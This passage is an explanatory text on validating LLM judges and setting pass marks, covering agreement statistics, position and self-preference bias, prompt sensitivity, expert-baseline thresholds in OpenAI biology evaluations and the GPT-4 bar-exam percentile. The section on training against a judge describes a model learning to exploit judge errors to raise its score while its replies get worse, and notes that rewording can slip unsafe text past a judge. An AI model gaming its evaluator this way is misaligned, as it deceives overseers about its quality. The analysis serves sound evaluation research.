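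Judges that did well on one benchmark often did badly on another:

| Judge | MT-Bench kappa (rank) | JudgeBench kappa (rank) | Position bias on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.057 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.020 |
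| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 (18) | 0.289 (19) | 0.192 |

The paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but the paper's kappas put Llama 3.3 70B fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a shift of 15. Ranks on MT-Bench don't mean much, because the kappas of neighbouring judges there differ by only 0.006 on average. JudgeBench separates the judges far more clearly, with kappas from 0.27 to 0.88. The two benchmarks also test different skills, since a judge can be good at predicting which answer people will like but poor at noticing which is correct.

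The last column shows *position bias*. Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. Qwen 3 8B had the largest bias, at 0.192, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.125. Yet these two judges were among the most consistent when given the same items again, with test-retest reliabilities of 0.992 and 0.988. A judge can be both consistent and biased because one that always chose the first answer would give the same verdicts every time, whatever the answers said.

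From these results, Norman and colleagues drew up a minimum protocol for validating a judge:

1. Report kappa or alpha next to any percentage, and treat it as the main figure.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times with its randomness setting at zero, and make sure the software generates new verdicts instead of returning stored ones.
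4. Test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The limit of 0.10 is a convention like those in the previous section. DeepSeek V3.2 would pass with a bias of 0.094, which is large enough to decide many close comparisons. The protocol also doesn't require separate results for each criterion or model family, which the invented company would need.

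### Repeat runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a judge can give the same reply different marks on different runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier (*Rating Roulette*, 2025) ran three judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. On MT-Bench, the alpha between a judge's own runs was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a DeepSeek model and 0.56 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict all three times on only 61.3% of comparisons. The judges were more consistent when they checked whether a summary contradicted its source article, with alphas of 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79 in the same order.

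Turning off randomness makes a judge's runs more alike but doesn't make its verdicts more accurate. In the summary test, Qwen 3's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries) was 79.4% for a typical single run and 79.2% with randomness off. Taking the majority verdict of three random runs raised it to 80.6%. The other two judges showed the same pattern and gained about two points from voting.

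Voting can't remove an error that the judge makes every time. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested this in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, using a small Qwen judge on LLMBar, a set of comparisons designed to mislead judges. Accuracy was 46.3% with one vote and 48.2% with five. The Qwen judges' errors had a correlation of at least 0.94 across repeated votes, so the extra votes mostly repeated the first.

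Randomness affects single verdicts much more than totals. Suppose the company's judge gives effectively random verdicts, with even odds, on 120 of its 1,000 replies. The number marked MET will usually stay within 11 of its average, or about one percentage point, because most of the random changes cancel out. A difference that small matters only if the score is close to the pass mark. But if one of those 120 replies is dangerous, the judge has an even chance of missing it on any run. The company could send replies whose marks change between runs to a clinician.

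### Swapped answers and longer answers

Position bias matters most when one model's answers always come first. If two models are equally good and the judge chooses the first answer 60% of the time, the model shown first will appear to win 60% to 40%. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results removes that advantage.

The order of the answers can affect many verdicts even when the average bias is low, because changes in opposite directions cancel. In Norman and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini had a position bias of only 0.047 on MT-Bench, but swapping the answers changed 13% of its verdicts on that benchmark and 38% on JudgeBench. For Llama 3.3 70B, the swap changed 8% on MT-Bench and 25% on JudgeBench. The company should therefore report how many verdicts changed as well as the average bias.

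When a verdict reverses after the order of the two answers is swapped, researchers usually count the pair as a tie, which can discard a lot of information. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports that 55.4% of verdicts reversed in a panel of four older open-weight judges, and 78.8% for the Gemma judge. A judge that picked at random would reverse only half the time, so Gemma's verdicts depended systematically on order.

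The company's judge marks one reply at a time, so there is no pair of answers to swap. The company can still test for a similar effect by changing the order of the criteria or by listing UNMET before MET in the instructions.

Recent judges no longer show much of the well-known bias toward longer answers, at least in ordinary comparisons. For all 21 judges in Norman and colleagues' study, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. The study used only one prompt for these comparisons, and other tests still find the bias. When Yang and colleagues padded answers with a fixed, harmless passage, the measured bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen judge and still about 0.13 for the newer MiniMax models. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports length bias in three judges but none in a fourth, Skywork.

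Position bias has also nearly disappeared in some judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.002) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.004). But newer models are not always better. Before testing the latest models, Norman and colleagues predicted that three built to reason before answering would all have a bias below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, although the researchers had switched off the reasoning to make the judges comparable.

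### Reworded instructions

A judge's marks should not change because someone fixes a typo in its prompt. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested this using *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that can separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. They used it to separate the quality of a reply from the way a judge scores under a particular prompt.

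They wrote four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Their model gives the probability that reply j gets a score of at least k under version p:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_p(θ_j − β_pk)))

Here θ_j is the quality of the reply, which is the same for all four versions. The threshold β_pk is the quality at which a reply has an even chance of scoring k or higher, and α_p measures how sharply the judge separates replies on either side of that threshold. A typo that makes the judge stricter raises β_pk without changing θ_j.

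The first phase of the method uses no human ratings and produces two figures. One measures consistency across four versions of the prompt. For each version, the researchers calculate how much quality varies among replies with the same score, then divide the standard deviation of the four results by their mean. They accept values up to 0.10, a limit that is partly a convention from analytical chemistry. The other figure is the reliability of the quality estimates, which should be at least 0.70, a threshold from psychological testing.

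None of the seven judges met both limits on every criterion. When GPT-4o-mini scored summaries, its inconsistency was 0.04 for relevance but 0.92 for factual consistency. A company that tested only relevance would have thought its prompt very robust. All seven judges had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53 when scoring whether a chat reply was understandable.

The remedy depends on whether consistency or reliability is poor. More detailed instructions usually improved consistency. Adding step-by-step reasoning as well cut Llama 4 Maverick's average inconsistency from 0.25 to 0.06 but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 0.16 to 0.33, according to Choi and colleagues' slides. Replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one improved reliability, raising GPT-4o's from 0.57 to 0.95 on how natural a reply sounded.

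Only judges that pass the first phase should go on to the second, which compares them with people. Judges of text often rank items much as people do but spread their scores differently, which rescaling can fix. In image tasks, the correlation with human scores was close to zero. Rescaling can't help there, because the judges were probably assessing something else.

### Reformatted and rewritten replies

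The wording of the replies can matter as much as the wording of the prompt. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software for testing this, released by RAND, an American research organisation. A language model makes altered copies of replies, people can review the copies, and the software checks whether the judge gives each one the expected mark. For example, adding blank lines or paraphrasing a reply should not change its mark, but rewriting an acceptable reply so that it breaks the rubric should reverse it.

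Dev and colleagues tried the software on four judges. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected mark, averaged over all four:

| Benchmark | Same text again | Layout changed | Paraphrased | Rewritten to reverse the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade (school essays, scored 1 to 6) | 38% | 35% to 53% | 60% | – |
| HarmBench (harmful content) | 68% | 50% to 62% | 72% | 63% |
| FORTRESS (security and public safety) | 83% | 73% to 83% | 58% | 50% |

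They conclude that layout changes do more damage than paraphrases. That holds for Persuade and HarmBench, but on FORTRESS paraphrases did more. In the first column, judges often failed to give the expected mark on unaltered text, so extra blank lines cannot explain all the failures in the second column. On Persuade, layout may have had no effect. Each test used only about ten items per benchmark, which gives a margin of error of up to 30 points for a single judge.

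The last column is the most worrying for a safety evaluation. On FORTRESS, the judges marked only half of the rewritten replies correctly. The software can also edit records of AI agents at work. When it added a violation to each of 16 records, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 and the other three judges caught 14 each. Opus correctly passed 15 of 16 records edited to remove violations, so it erred mainly by being too lenient.

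For its own test, the company could take 100 replies, make one harmless change and one serious change to each, and run the judge twice on the originals. Comparing the two runs shows how many marks change by chance. Any additional changes after the harmless edits are due to wording or layout.

### Results by criterion and topic

The psychosis study mentioned earlier shows how an average can hide low agreement on a single criterion. The researchers collected 64 replies to messages from simulated users with psychosis, and two people marked each reply on seven criteria. They agreed at a kappa of 0.80 and settled their disagreements by discussion. The three AI judges' average kappas with these agreed marks ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, but kappas on single criteria ranged from 0.34 for Kimi to 1.00 for Gemini.

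Gemini's perfect score was for noticing when a reply failed to suggest professional help, which is easy to check because the suggestion is either in the text or missing. The judges had more trouble deciding whether a reply encouraged or built on a delusion. The three judges' majority verdict had a kappa of 0.74 overall, but only 0.34 on that criterion.

This is a serious weakness. One of the 64 replies was to a user who described green shadows trying to steal their powers. A Llama model advised the user to put up a protective barrier, "physical or metaphysical". A company that looked only at the 0.74 might trust the panel to catch replies like this. Each criterion's kappa is uncertain with 64 replies, and the raters had no clinical training, but 0.34 is a good reason to keep people marking that criterion.

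Agreement can also vary widely by topic. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, six judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each reply, including whether it was safe. Some replies concerned violence, crime or self-harm, while others gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or made decisions about people. The judges' alpha on safety was 0.60 for the first group in English and −0.04 for the second, partly because Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it. The other judges didn't apply this rule, and the instructions didn't specify whether they should.

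Individual judges were also inconsistent across languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked one piece of advice safe in English but marked its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking a warning that the English version also lacked. A company with users in several languages should validate its judge in each of them and make sure that high agreement on routine topics doesn't hide poor agreement on difficult ones.

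### Results by model family

A judge that is equally lenient to every model raises all scores but leaves their order unchanged. It can push a weak model over a fixed pass mark, but the company can measure the leniency and correct for it. A judge that is more lenient to some models than to others also changes which model looks better, and no single correction works for all models.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people's expectations affect their use of chatbots, used GPT-5 to score images, messages and jokes that people had made with help from GPT or Claude models. Human raters scored a sample of the same work without knowing which model had helped. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-5's average score was higher than the raters' by 0.33 points for work made with GPT models (3.85 against 3.52) and by 0.16 points for work made with Claude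 models (3.56 against 3.40).

Suppose human raters would give one GPT model 3.50 and one Claude model 3.60:

| Tested model | Human raters | Judge adds 0.33 to both | Judge adds 0.33 to GPT and 0.16 to Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT model | 3.50 | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| Claude model | 3.60 | 3.93 | 3.76 |

The raters rate the Claude model higher, and it stays ahead if scoring is equally lenient to both models, but uneven leniency puts the GPT model first. In Morabito and colleagues' data, the difference in leniency could be chance (p = 0.07), and correcting for model family didn't change their conclusions. A difference of that size would still matter when comparing two models with similar scores.

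One possible cause is *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own writing or that of related models. It is easy to confuse with differences in answer quality. Awuni and colleagues had judges from four families compare answers from all four, without any judge seeing its own answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 16 points more support than it gave other answers, while the Yi judge gave Yi answers slightly less. Qwen's answers were also the strongest and Yi's the weakest, so these gaps alone don't show that the Qwen judge was biased or the Yi judge fair.

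The right way to test whether judges favour their own model family is to have different judges score the same answers. Qwen answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other judges. Yi answers got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both judges favoured their own family by 7.6 points. The average across the four families was 6.7 points, which is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in one top-ten ranking. Much of the preference was associated with familiarity, as judges could more easily predict text from their own family.

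Those judges are old, and results for newer ones are mixed. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in medical evaluations even after allowing for answer position and how generously a judge scores overall. Hiding the models' names did little to reduce it, presumably because judges respond to the writing itself. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, found no strong sign that leading models scored their own families more leniently. The company can check its own judge by having clinicians mark a sample of replies from each family, then comparing the gaps between the judge's marks and the clinicians' across families. A judge from a family it isn't testing avoids the most obvious conflict, but may still be more lenient to some families than to others.

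### When the judge model changes

Companies often replace a judge when a newer model comes out, assuming it will be better. Yang and colleagues tested this assumption with four sizes of Qwen 3 and four successive MiniMax releases, on four datasets. Of these upgrades, only the step from the smallest Qwen model to the next produced a clear gain, and only on two datasets. The latest MiniMax release, M2.7, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

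Upgrades may help more on some tasks than others. In Norman and colleagues' results, kappa on JudgeBench rose from 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.606 for GPT-5.4, but on MT-Bench it rose only from 0.451 to 0.457.

As the previous section showed, replacing the judge can change a model's score even if both judges agree with the clinicians equally often. If each judge matches the clinicians on 180 of 200 replies but their mistakes fall on different replies, the judges disagree with each other on 40. Suppose the old judge gave last year's chat assistant 73%, and the new judge gives this year's 77%. The company can't tell whether the assistant improved or the new judge is more lenient. To find out, it should keep last year's replies and have the new judge score them too.

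Norman and colleagues point out that providers sometimes update hosted models without announcing it, so the company may not know that its judge has changed. Scoring the same set of replies every month would reveal most such changes, and comparing the new marks with the clinicians' original ones would show whether the judge had got better or worse.

### When a model trains on the judge's scores

Developers also use judges in training. The model writes many replies, the judge scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. This reinforces anything that raises the score, including features the judge scores highly by mistake.

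Suppose the company's judge wrongly marks dangerous replies MET if they end with a helpline number. Only 2 of the 200 validation replies are like this, so the mistake lowers agreement by one percentage point. During training, such replies earn full marks, and the model writes more of them. If they grow to 40 in every 200, agreement on the model's new replies falls by another 19 points, even though the judge hasn't changed. The model's score rises while its replies get worse, and agreement on the old validation set stays high.

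The people who fooled e-rater with repeated paragraphs had to think of the trick themselves, but training can find one by trial and error without anyone intending it. The studies above found that padding still sways some judges and that rewording a reply can change a safety verdict. The six-judge study warns that such rewording could help people get unsafe text past a judge. In the study by Chen and colleagues, judges set to be steady missed about two-thirds of the edits that should have changed their verdicts. None of these experiments trained a model against its judge, so they identify weaknesses that training could exploit but don't show how often it does.

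Using one judge for training and another for the final evaluation helps if the two make different mistakes. They may not, since Yang and colleagues found that even judges from different families made many of the same errors. The company also needs clinicians to mark a new sample of replies from the trained model. The sample should include many replies that the judge marked MET, because any trick the model had learned for satisfying the judge would appear in those.

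## Setting the pass mark

Once the company trusts its judge, it still has to decide what score is good enough. Its pass mark of 75% is a round number that nobody has justified.

A pass mark can be absolute or relative. An *absolute* mark is set at the performance that is good enough for a purpose, as in a driving test. A *relative* mark depends on how the candidate compares with a group, as when a university admits the hundred best applicants, however good they are. In AI evaluations the usual relative mark is a *percentile cut-off*, the score that a given share of a human reference group falls below. If four-fifths of a group of experts score below 54%, then 54% is the group's 80th percentile.

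The company could use either kind of pass mark. Clinicians could decide how many poor replies are tolerable, or crisis-line volunteers could answer the same messages and the assistant would have to outscore 80% of them. The two marks can conflict. If hurried volunteers satisfy the rubric only half the time, an assistant that satisfies it 60% of the time might beat most of them while still failing 40% of distressed users. If the volunteers are very good, an assistant could score below all of them and still be safe enough to release.

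### Three ways to set an absolute mark

School and professional examiners have worked on absolute marks for decades. The best-known method is the *Angoff method*, which William Angoff, a psychologist at the testing organisation ETS, described in 1971 and credited to his colleague Ledyard Tucker. A panel first agrees on what a borderline candidate, someone only just good enough, is like. Each panellist then estimates the probability that this candidate would get each item right. The sum of a panellist's probabilities is the score they expect from the candidate, and the pass mark is the average of these scores across the panel.

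Suppose three clinicians do this for five of the company's test messages:

| Message | Clinician A | Clinician B | Clinician C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't sleep before an exam | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Recently lost a parent | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Had a panic attack at work | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Mentions giving away belongings | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Makes an alarming remark, then laughs it off | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
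| Expected score out of 5 | 4.00 | 3.40 | 4.25 |
| As a percentage | 80% | 68% | 85% |

The three panellists' estimates average 78%. Because the panel is so small and its estimates are so far apart, the standard error is about five points. A panel of twelve with the same spread would halve that. Panels usually discuss their estimates, look at how hard each item proved in practice, and then estimate again.

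The method depends on how well panellists can picture the borderline candidate. A teacher has met many borderline pupils, but nobody has comparable experience of borderline chat assistants, which may handle a subtle message well and mishandle an easy one. Panellists can also easily confuse what a borderline assistant *would* do with what it *should* do. Clinician B expects it to mishandle the message about belongings six times in ten. That may be a fair forecast for a mediocre assistant, but an assistant that fails that often is arguably not good enough to release, and so not borderline.

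The total can also hide the most important failures. An assistant that always misses the sign about belongings but always handles the other four messages well scores 80% and passes. The company can prevent this by setting a separate, higher mark for dangerous messages.

The *bookmark method*, which researchers at the test publisher CTB/McGraw-Hill introduced in 1996, spares panellists from estimating hundreds of probabilities. Testers use past results to order the items from easiest to hardest. Each panellist reads the items in order and places a bookmark where the borderline candidate's chance of success drops below an agreed level, usually two-thirds. Testers then use item response theory, which Choi and colleagues used to study judges, to convert the bookmark's position into a score.

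For example, let five messages have difficulties (β) of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and let an assistant of ability θ handle each one well with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

A panellist places the bookmark just after the third message. To have a two-thirds chance on that message, an assistant needs an ability of 0.69. Its chances on the five messages are 0.94, 0.84, 0.67, 0.42 and 0.21, which add up to 3.08, so the pass mark is 62%. If the panel had agreed on an even chance and put the bookmark in the same place, the pass mark would be 50%. With a four-fifths chance, it would be 73%. Panellists should move their bookmarks to compensate, but that is hard to do by intuition.

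The *contrasting-groups method* starts from candidates instead of items. People who know the candidates' work sort them into those who are good enough and those who aren't, without seeing their test scores. Both groups take the test, and the testers look for the mark that best separates them. Suppose clinicians have held long conversations with 40 past versions of the assistant and consider 20 of them fit for release:

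| Pass mark | Unfit versions that pass | Fit versions that fail | Total errors | Errors if an unfit pass counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 9 | 1 | 10 | 28 |
| 70% | 6 | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| 75% | 3 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| 80% | 1 | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| 85% | 0 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

A mark of 75% produces the fewest errors. If the company thinks that releasing an unfit assistant is three times as bad as holding back a fit one, 80% is better. The table makes that trade-off explicit, which the other two methods don't. But the method needs a trustworthy way to sort the versions into fit and unfit without using the test, and few companies have 40 versions that clinicians know well. Even with 40, reclassifying two or three could move the best mark by five points.

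### Are all pass marks arbitrary?

In 1978, when American states were introducing minimum competency tests in schools, the educational researcher Gene Glass reviewed the available ways of setting their pass marks in an article called *Standards and Criteria*. He concluded that every mark is either openly arbitrary or follows from arbitrary premises. Skill in reading or arithmetic grows gradually, so no score marks the point where a pupil stops being incompetent. A mark of 80% often starts from the idea that pupils should get everything right, minus an allowance for slips, but nothing determines whether the allowance should be 20 points or 10. Panels don't solve the problem, because different panels and methods produce different marks for the same test.

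Glass thought people could more safely judge whether performance had risen or fallen than whether it was good enough. Some AI evaluations also measure change. OpenAI, for example, decided in advance that a 30% increase in a biochemistry score between models would call for further investigation. But a company deciding whether to release an assistant also has to judge whether it is good enough, because an assistant can improve every year and still be unsafe.

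James Popham, another researcher in educational testing, replied that "arbitrary" can mean either capricious or based on someone's judgment, as a court's sentence is. Pass marks are always arbitrary in the second sense, but they needn't be capricious. Similarly, no fact about cars or children shows that the speed limit near a school should be 30 miles per hour rather than 28, but there are good reasons to set it at 30 rather than 60.

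One of OpenAI's biology tests shows how far reasons can narrow the choice of pass mark. A model is given five similar proteins designed to bind to a target and has to find the only one that does. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, sets the mark for concern at 50% correct. The argument is that biological projects have many steps and errors compound, so a model's help matters only when its success rate per step is fairly high. The arithmetic supports this, since a five-step project succeeds 59% of the time if each step works 90% of the time, but only 3% of the time at 50% and 0.2% at 30%.

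That is a reason for a high mark, but not for 50% in particular. A little over four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that OpenAI had used a 30% mark in the past, citing a survey of 20 experts and the judgment of its own specialists. The models in the two cards scored between 0% and 8%, so the difference between the marks did not affect any verdict.

Michael Kane, who worked on test validity, later set out what evidence can support a pass mark. Researchers can check the procedure, such as whether the panellists were qualified and understood the task. They can check whether a second panel would arrive at a similar mark. They can also look for outside evidence that candidates who pass do better at the real task than those who fail. A capricious mark would probably fail these checks.

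Glass was right that none of this produces a single correct number. A practical solution is to report how the verdict changes across the marks that reasonable people might defend. If the company's clinicians individually favour marks from 68% to 85%, an assistant that scores 90% passes at every one of those marks. An assistant that scores 77% would pass with a mark of 75% but fail with one of 78%, and the company should admit that its choice of mark decided the result.

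### OpenAI's expert baselines

OpenAI sets the pass mark for several of its biology tests from the scores of human experts rather than a panel's judgment of what is good enough. Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, a model counts as "High" in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. OpenAI considers hands-on laboratory skill one of the main obstacles for novices, so it runs four tests of whether a model can find and fix what went wrong in an experiment.

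Passing these tests is bad news, because it suggests that the model needs stronger safeguards. The cautious choice is therefore a low mark, whereas for the invented company's assistant it is a high one. For the same reason, OpenAI also reports a score that counts every refusal as a success, since a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did as follows:

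| Test | Pass mark | Basis of the mark | Score | Score with refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published procedures) | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 PhD scientists | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | Consensus of experts | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished procedures) | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 PhD experts | 48.4% | 63.5% |

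Astra crossed three of the four marks when refusals were counted as successes, and two when they were not. OpenAI calls the marks "indicative" and treated Astra as High as a precaution. It says laboratory studies might eventually change that conclusion.

Expert baselines keep evaluators from setting the pass mark far too high. On the virology test, a model has to select every true statement in a list and no false ones, and the 36 virologists averaged only 22.1%. Without this baseline, an evaluator might have chosen a reasonable-looking absolute mark such as 75% and seen no cause for concern in a model that outscored nearly every virologist.

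The definition of High concerns novices, so a percentile of experts still has no direct connection with it. A model as good as the median expert might help a novice a great deal, which would justify a lower mark. But answering written questions is different from guiding someone through laboratory work, so even a model above the 80th percentile might help less than its score suggests. OpenAI's definition gives no reason to choose the 80th percentile over the 50th or the 95th. The percentile only describes a level of performance, so someone still has to make the absolute judgment that a model at that level is dangerous.

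### How little twelve people fix a percentile

Experts wrote the 156 questions in TroubleshootingBench about 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves. Twelve other experts took the test, and the 80th percentile of their scores was 36.4%. A sample of twelve gives only a very rough estimate of the 80th percentile for all such experts.

Suppose the twelve were a random sample of a large population of experts. Each then has a probability of 0.8 of scoring below the population's true 80th percentile. The probability that exactly j of them do is

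P(j) = C(12, j) × 0.8^j × 0.2^(12 − j)

where C(12, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from twelve. The probability that all twelve score below it is 0.8^12, or 7%. In that case even the best score in the sample is too low.

The same formula gives a range for the true 80th percentile. The percentile lies between the sixth-highest score and the highest if at least seven of the twelve scores, but not all of them, fall below it. Adding up P(7) through P(11) gives a 91% probability of this, so the 91% range covers the entire top half of the group. Twelve scores can't provide a 95% range, because even the range from the lowest score to the highest contains the true 80th percentile only 93% of the time. Reaching 95% takes at least 14 people.

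Another way to see the problem is to ask where the expert who marks the 80th percentile of a sample stands in the whole population. The third-highest of twelve, for instance, might be an outstanding expert in a strong group or an average one in a weak group:

| Experts tested | Chance that all score below the true 80th percentile | Expert near the sample's 80th percentile | That expert's likely place in the population (95% range) |
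|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7% | 3rd-highest | 52nd to 95th percentile |
| 19 | 1.4% | 4th-highest | 60th to 94th |
| 36 | 0.03% | 7th-highest | 67th to 92nd |
| 100 | Almost zero | 20th-highest | 72nd to 87th |

The first three rows match the numbers of experts used to set the marks for TroubleshootingBench, ProtocolQA and the virology test. Increasing the group from 12 to 36 narrows the range, but with 100 experts it is still about 15 percentile points.

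How much this matters in points depends on how widely the experts' scores vary, which OpenAI doesn't report. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the 80th percentile is about 4 points, and the true mark could reasonably be anywhere from 28% to 45%. Astra's 48.4% would be above that range, but a model at 40% would pass the published mark of 36.4% without good evidence that it had reached the true one.

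All of these calculations assume random sampling, but the experts are the people the company could find who had time and agreed to take part. If the best specialists were too busy, the pass mark is too low, and testing more of the available people would make the estimate more precise without correcting this bias.

### How the baseline decides the verdict

The tacit-knowledge test has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical details that people normally learn by doing the work. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, gives two expert baselines for the test, 63% (the 80th percentile of PhD experts) and 80% (the expert consensus). Every model in the card scored above 63% and none scored above 80%, but GPT-5.2 Thinking rose to 83.3% when OpenAI counted refusals as successes. Whether that model passes therefore depends on which baseline is the pass mark and how refusals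 are scored, and neither choice has anything to do with its abilities.

The consensus is higher because it uses the experts' most common answer to each question, which removes many individual mistakes. Suppose three experts each answer 60% of questions correctly, and their errors fall independently and evenly on the three wrong options. If they gave their most common answer, and picked at random when all three differed, they would get 71% right. A model has to beat 63% to be ahead of most individual experts and 80% to be ahead of a panel of them. The individual baseline seems more relevant to a threshold about helping a novice who has no expert to ask, and it is also more cautious. OpenAI used the consensus as its mark for Astra.

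A single question can decide whether a model near the pass mark passes. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67% on this test. That is 49 of 60 questions correct, compared with 48 for the expert consensus.

How refusals are scored can matter even more. Astra's scores of 63.3% and 90.0% imply that it answered about 38 questions correctly, refused 16 and got 6 wrong. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, leaves refused questions out of its scores, which would give Astra 38 out of 44, or 86%. Counting refusals as successes gives an upper bound, which is sensible when the danger is underestimating a model. But a model that refused every question would score 100%, so the figure becomes less informative as refusals increase. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in some of Astra's adjusted scores to the model's safety training, not to greater ability. For some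 other tests, OpenAI uses a version of the model trained not to refuse, which avoids the problem.

Even the description of a baseline can change between system cards. The GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 cards call the 54% on ProtocolQA the "consensus" of the experts, while the Astra card calls it their 80th percentile. The two earlier cards also call the virologists' 22.1% a median, while the Astra card calls it a mean. These may be slips of wording, but readers need the right word to know whether a model outperforms most experts or a whole panel. The GPT-5.2 card also gives the median expert's score on ProtocolQA, 42%. If OpenAI had chosen that as its mark, Astra would have crossed it with its 45.4%, with refusals counted, and would have crossed all four marks instead of three.

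### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The best-known dispute over an AI percentile concerns GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and has since replaced. The company announced that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated version of the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* reported a score of 297, well above even Arizona's high pass mark of 273. News outlets and legal scholars widely repeated the top 10% claim.

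The exam has two halves worth 200 points each, one made up of 200 multiple-choice questions and the other of essays. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) reports that GPT-4 got 158 on the first half and 140 on the second, for a total of 298. Martínez also tried to find out where the 90th percentile came from. OpenAI's technical report cited sources for the percentiles on other exams but none for this one, and the organisation that writes the bar exam doesn't publish percentiles. In a footnote to an early draft, the researchers who had given GPT-4 the test mentioned only a chart that was "generally available online".

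GPT-4's bar exam score was at about the 68th percentile on Illinois's chart for July 2018. The claim that it scored at about the 90th percentile fits the state's chart for February 2019, which puts a score of 300 at that percentile. A given score earns a higher percentile in February because most people who take the exam then failed it in July, and repeaters score much lower. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were repeating the exam.

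July candidates include repeaters too, so Martínez also estimated GPT-4's place among people taking the exam for the first time. First-timers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. Examiners scale the essays to match, which gives an average total of 287.6. For the standard deviation, Martínez used the pass mark and pass rate in New York and the formula

σ = (x − μ) / z

where x is the pass mark, μ is the average and z is the number of standard deviations from the average that corresponds to the share of candidates who fail. The result is roughly 35 points. GPT-4's 298 is then about 0.3 standard deviations above the average, which is the 62nd percentile.

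The last comparison was with first-timers who passed, who are the people who become lawyers. About 31% of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark, and 62% score below GPT-4. Among the 69% who pass, the share below GPT-4 is therefore (62 − 31)/69, or 45%. Martínez's results section gives this figure, but the abstract gives 48%, which corresponds to a score of 300 in the paper's conversion table.

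| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The estimates in the last two rows assume that scores follow a bell curve. The last row also assumes that anyone who scored below 135 on one half failed the exam, although strong multiple-choice answers can make up for weak essays. Martínez concedes that this assumption is implausible, so the 15th percentile for essays is only a rough figure.

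None of the groups is wrong in itself. GPT-4 may well have outscored 90% of the people who took the Illinois exam at one February sitting. But readers naturally took "test takers" to mean typical candidates, or even lawyers. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* reported that Martínez said at a New York State Bar Association course that first-timers are the most accurate comparison, or people who passed if the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported that the researchers who ran the original test rejected the lower estimate.

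All these percentiles depend on GPT-4's score being accurate, and the essay half of that score is open to doubt. Official graders receive training, use a detailed guide for each question, and practise on a shared set of 30 essays until their scores are consistent. GPT-4's essays were graded by some of the paper's own authors, who were trained lawyers but reported no experience of grading bar exams. They compared the essays with "representative good answers" published by Maryland, but the scores those answers received are unknown. At first, they also knew which essays were GPT-4's. Independent lawyers later graded samples without knowing the source and gave equal or higher scores, which is somewhat reassuring, but they too apparently had no official guide or training.

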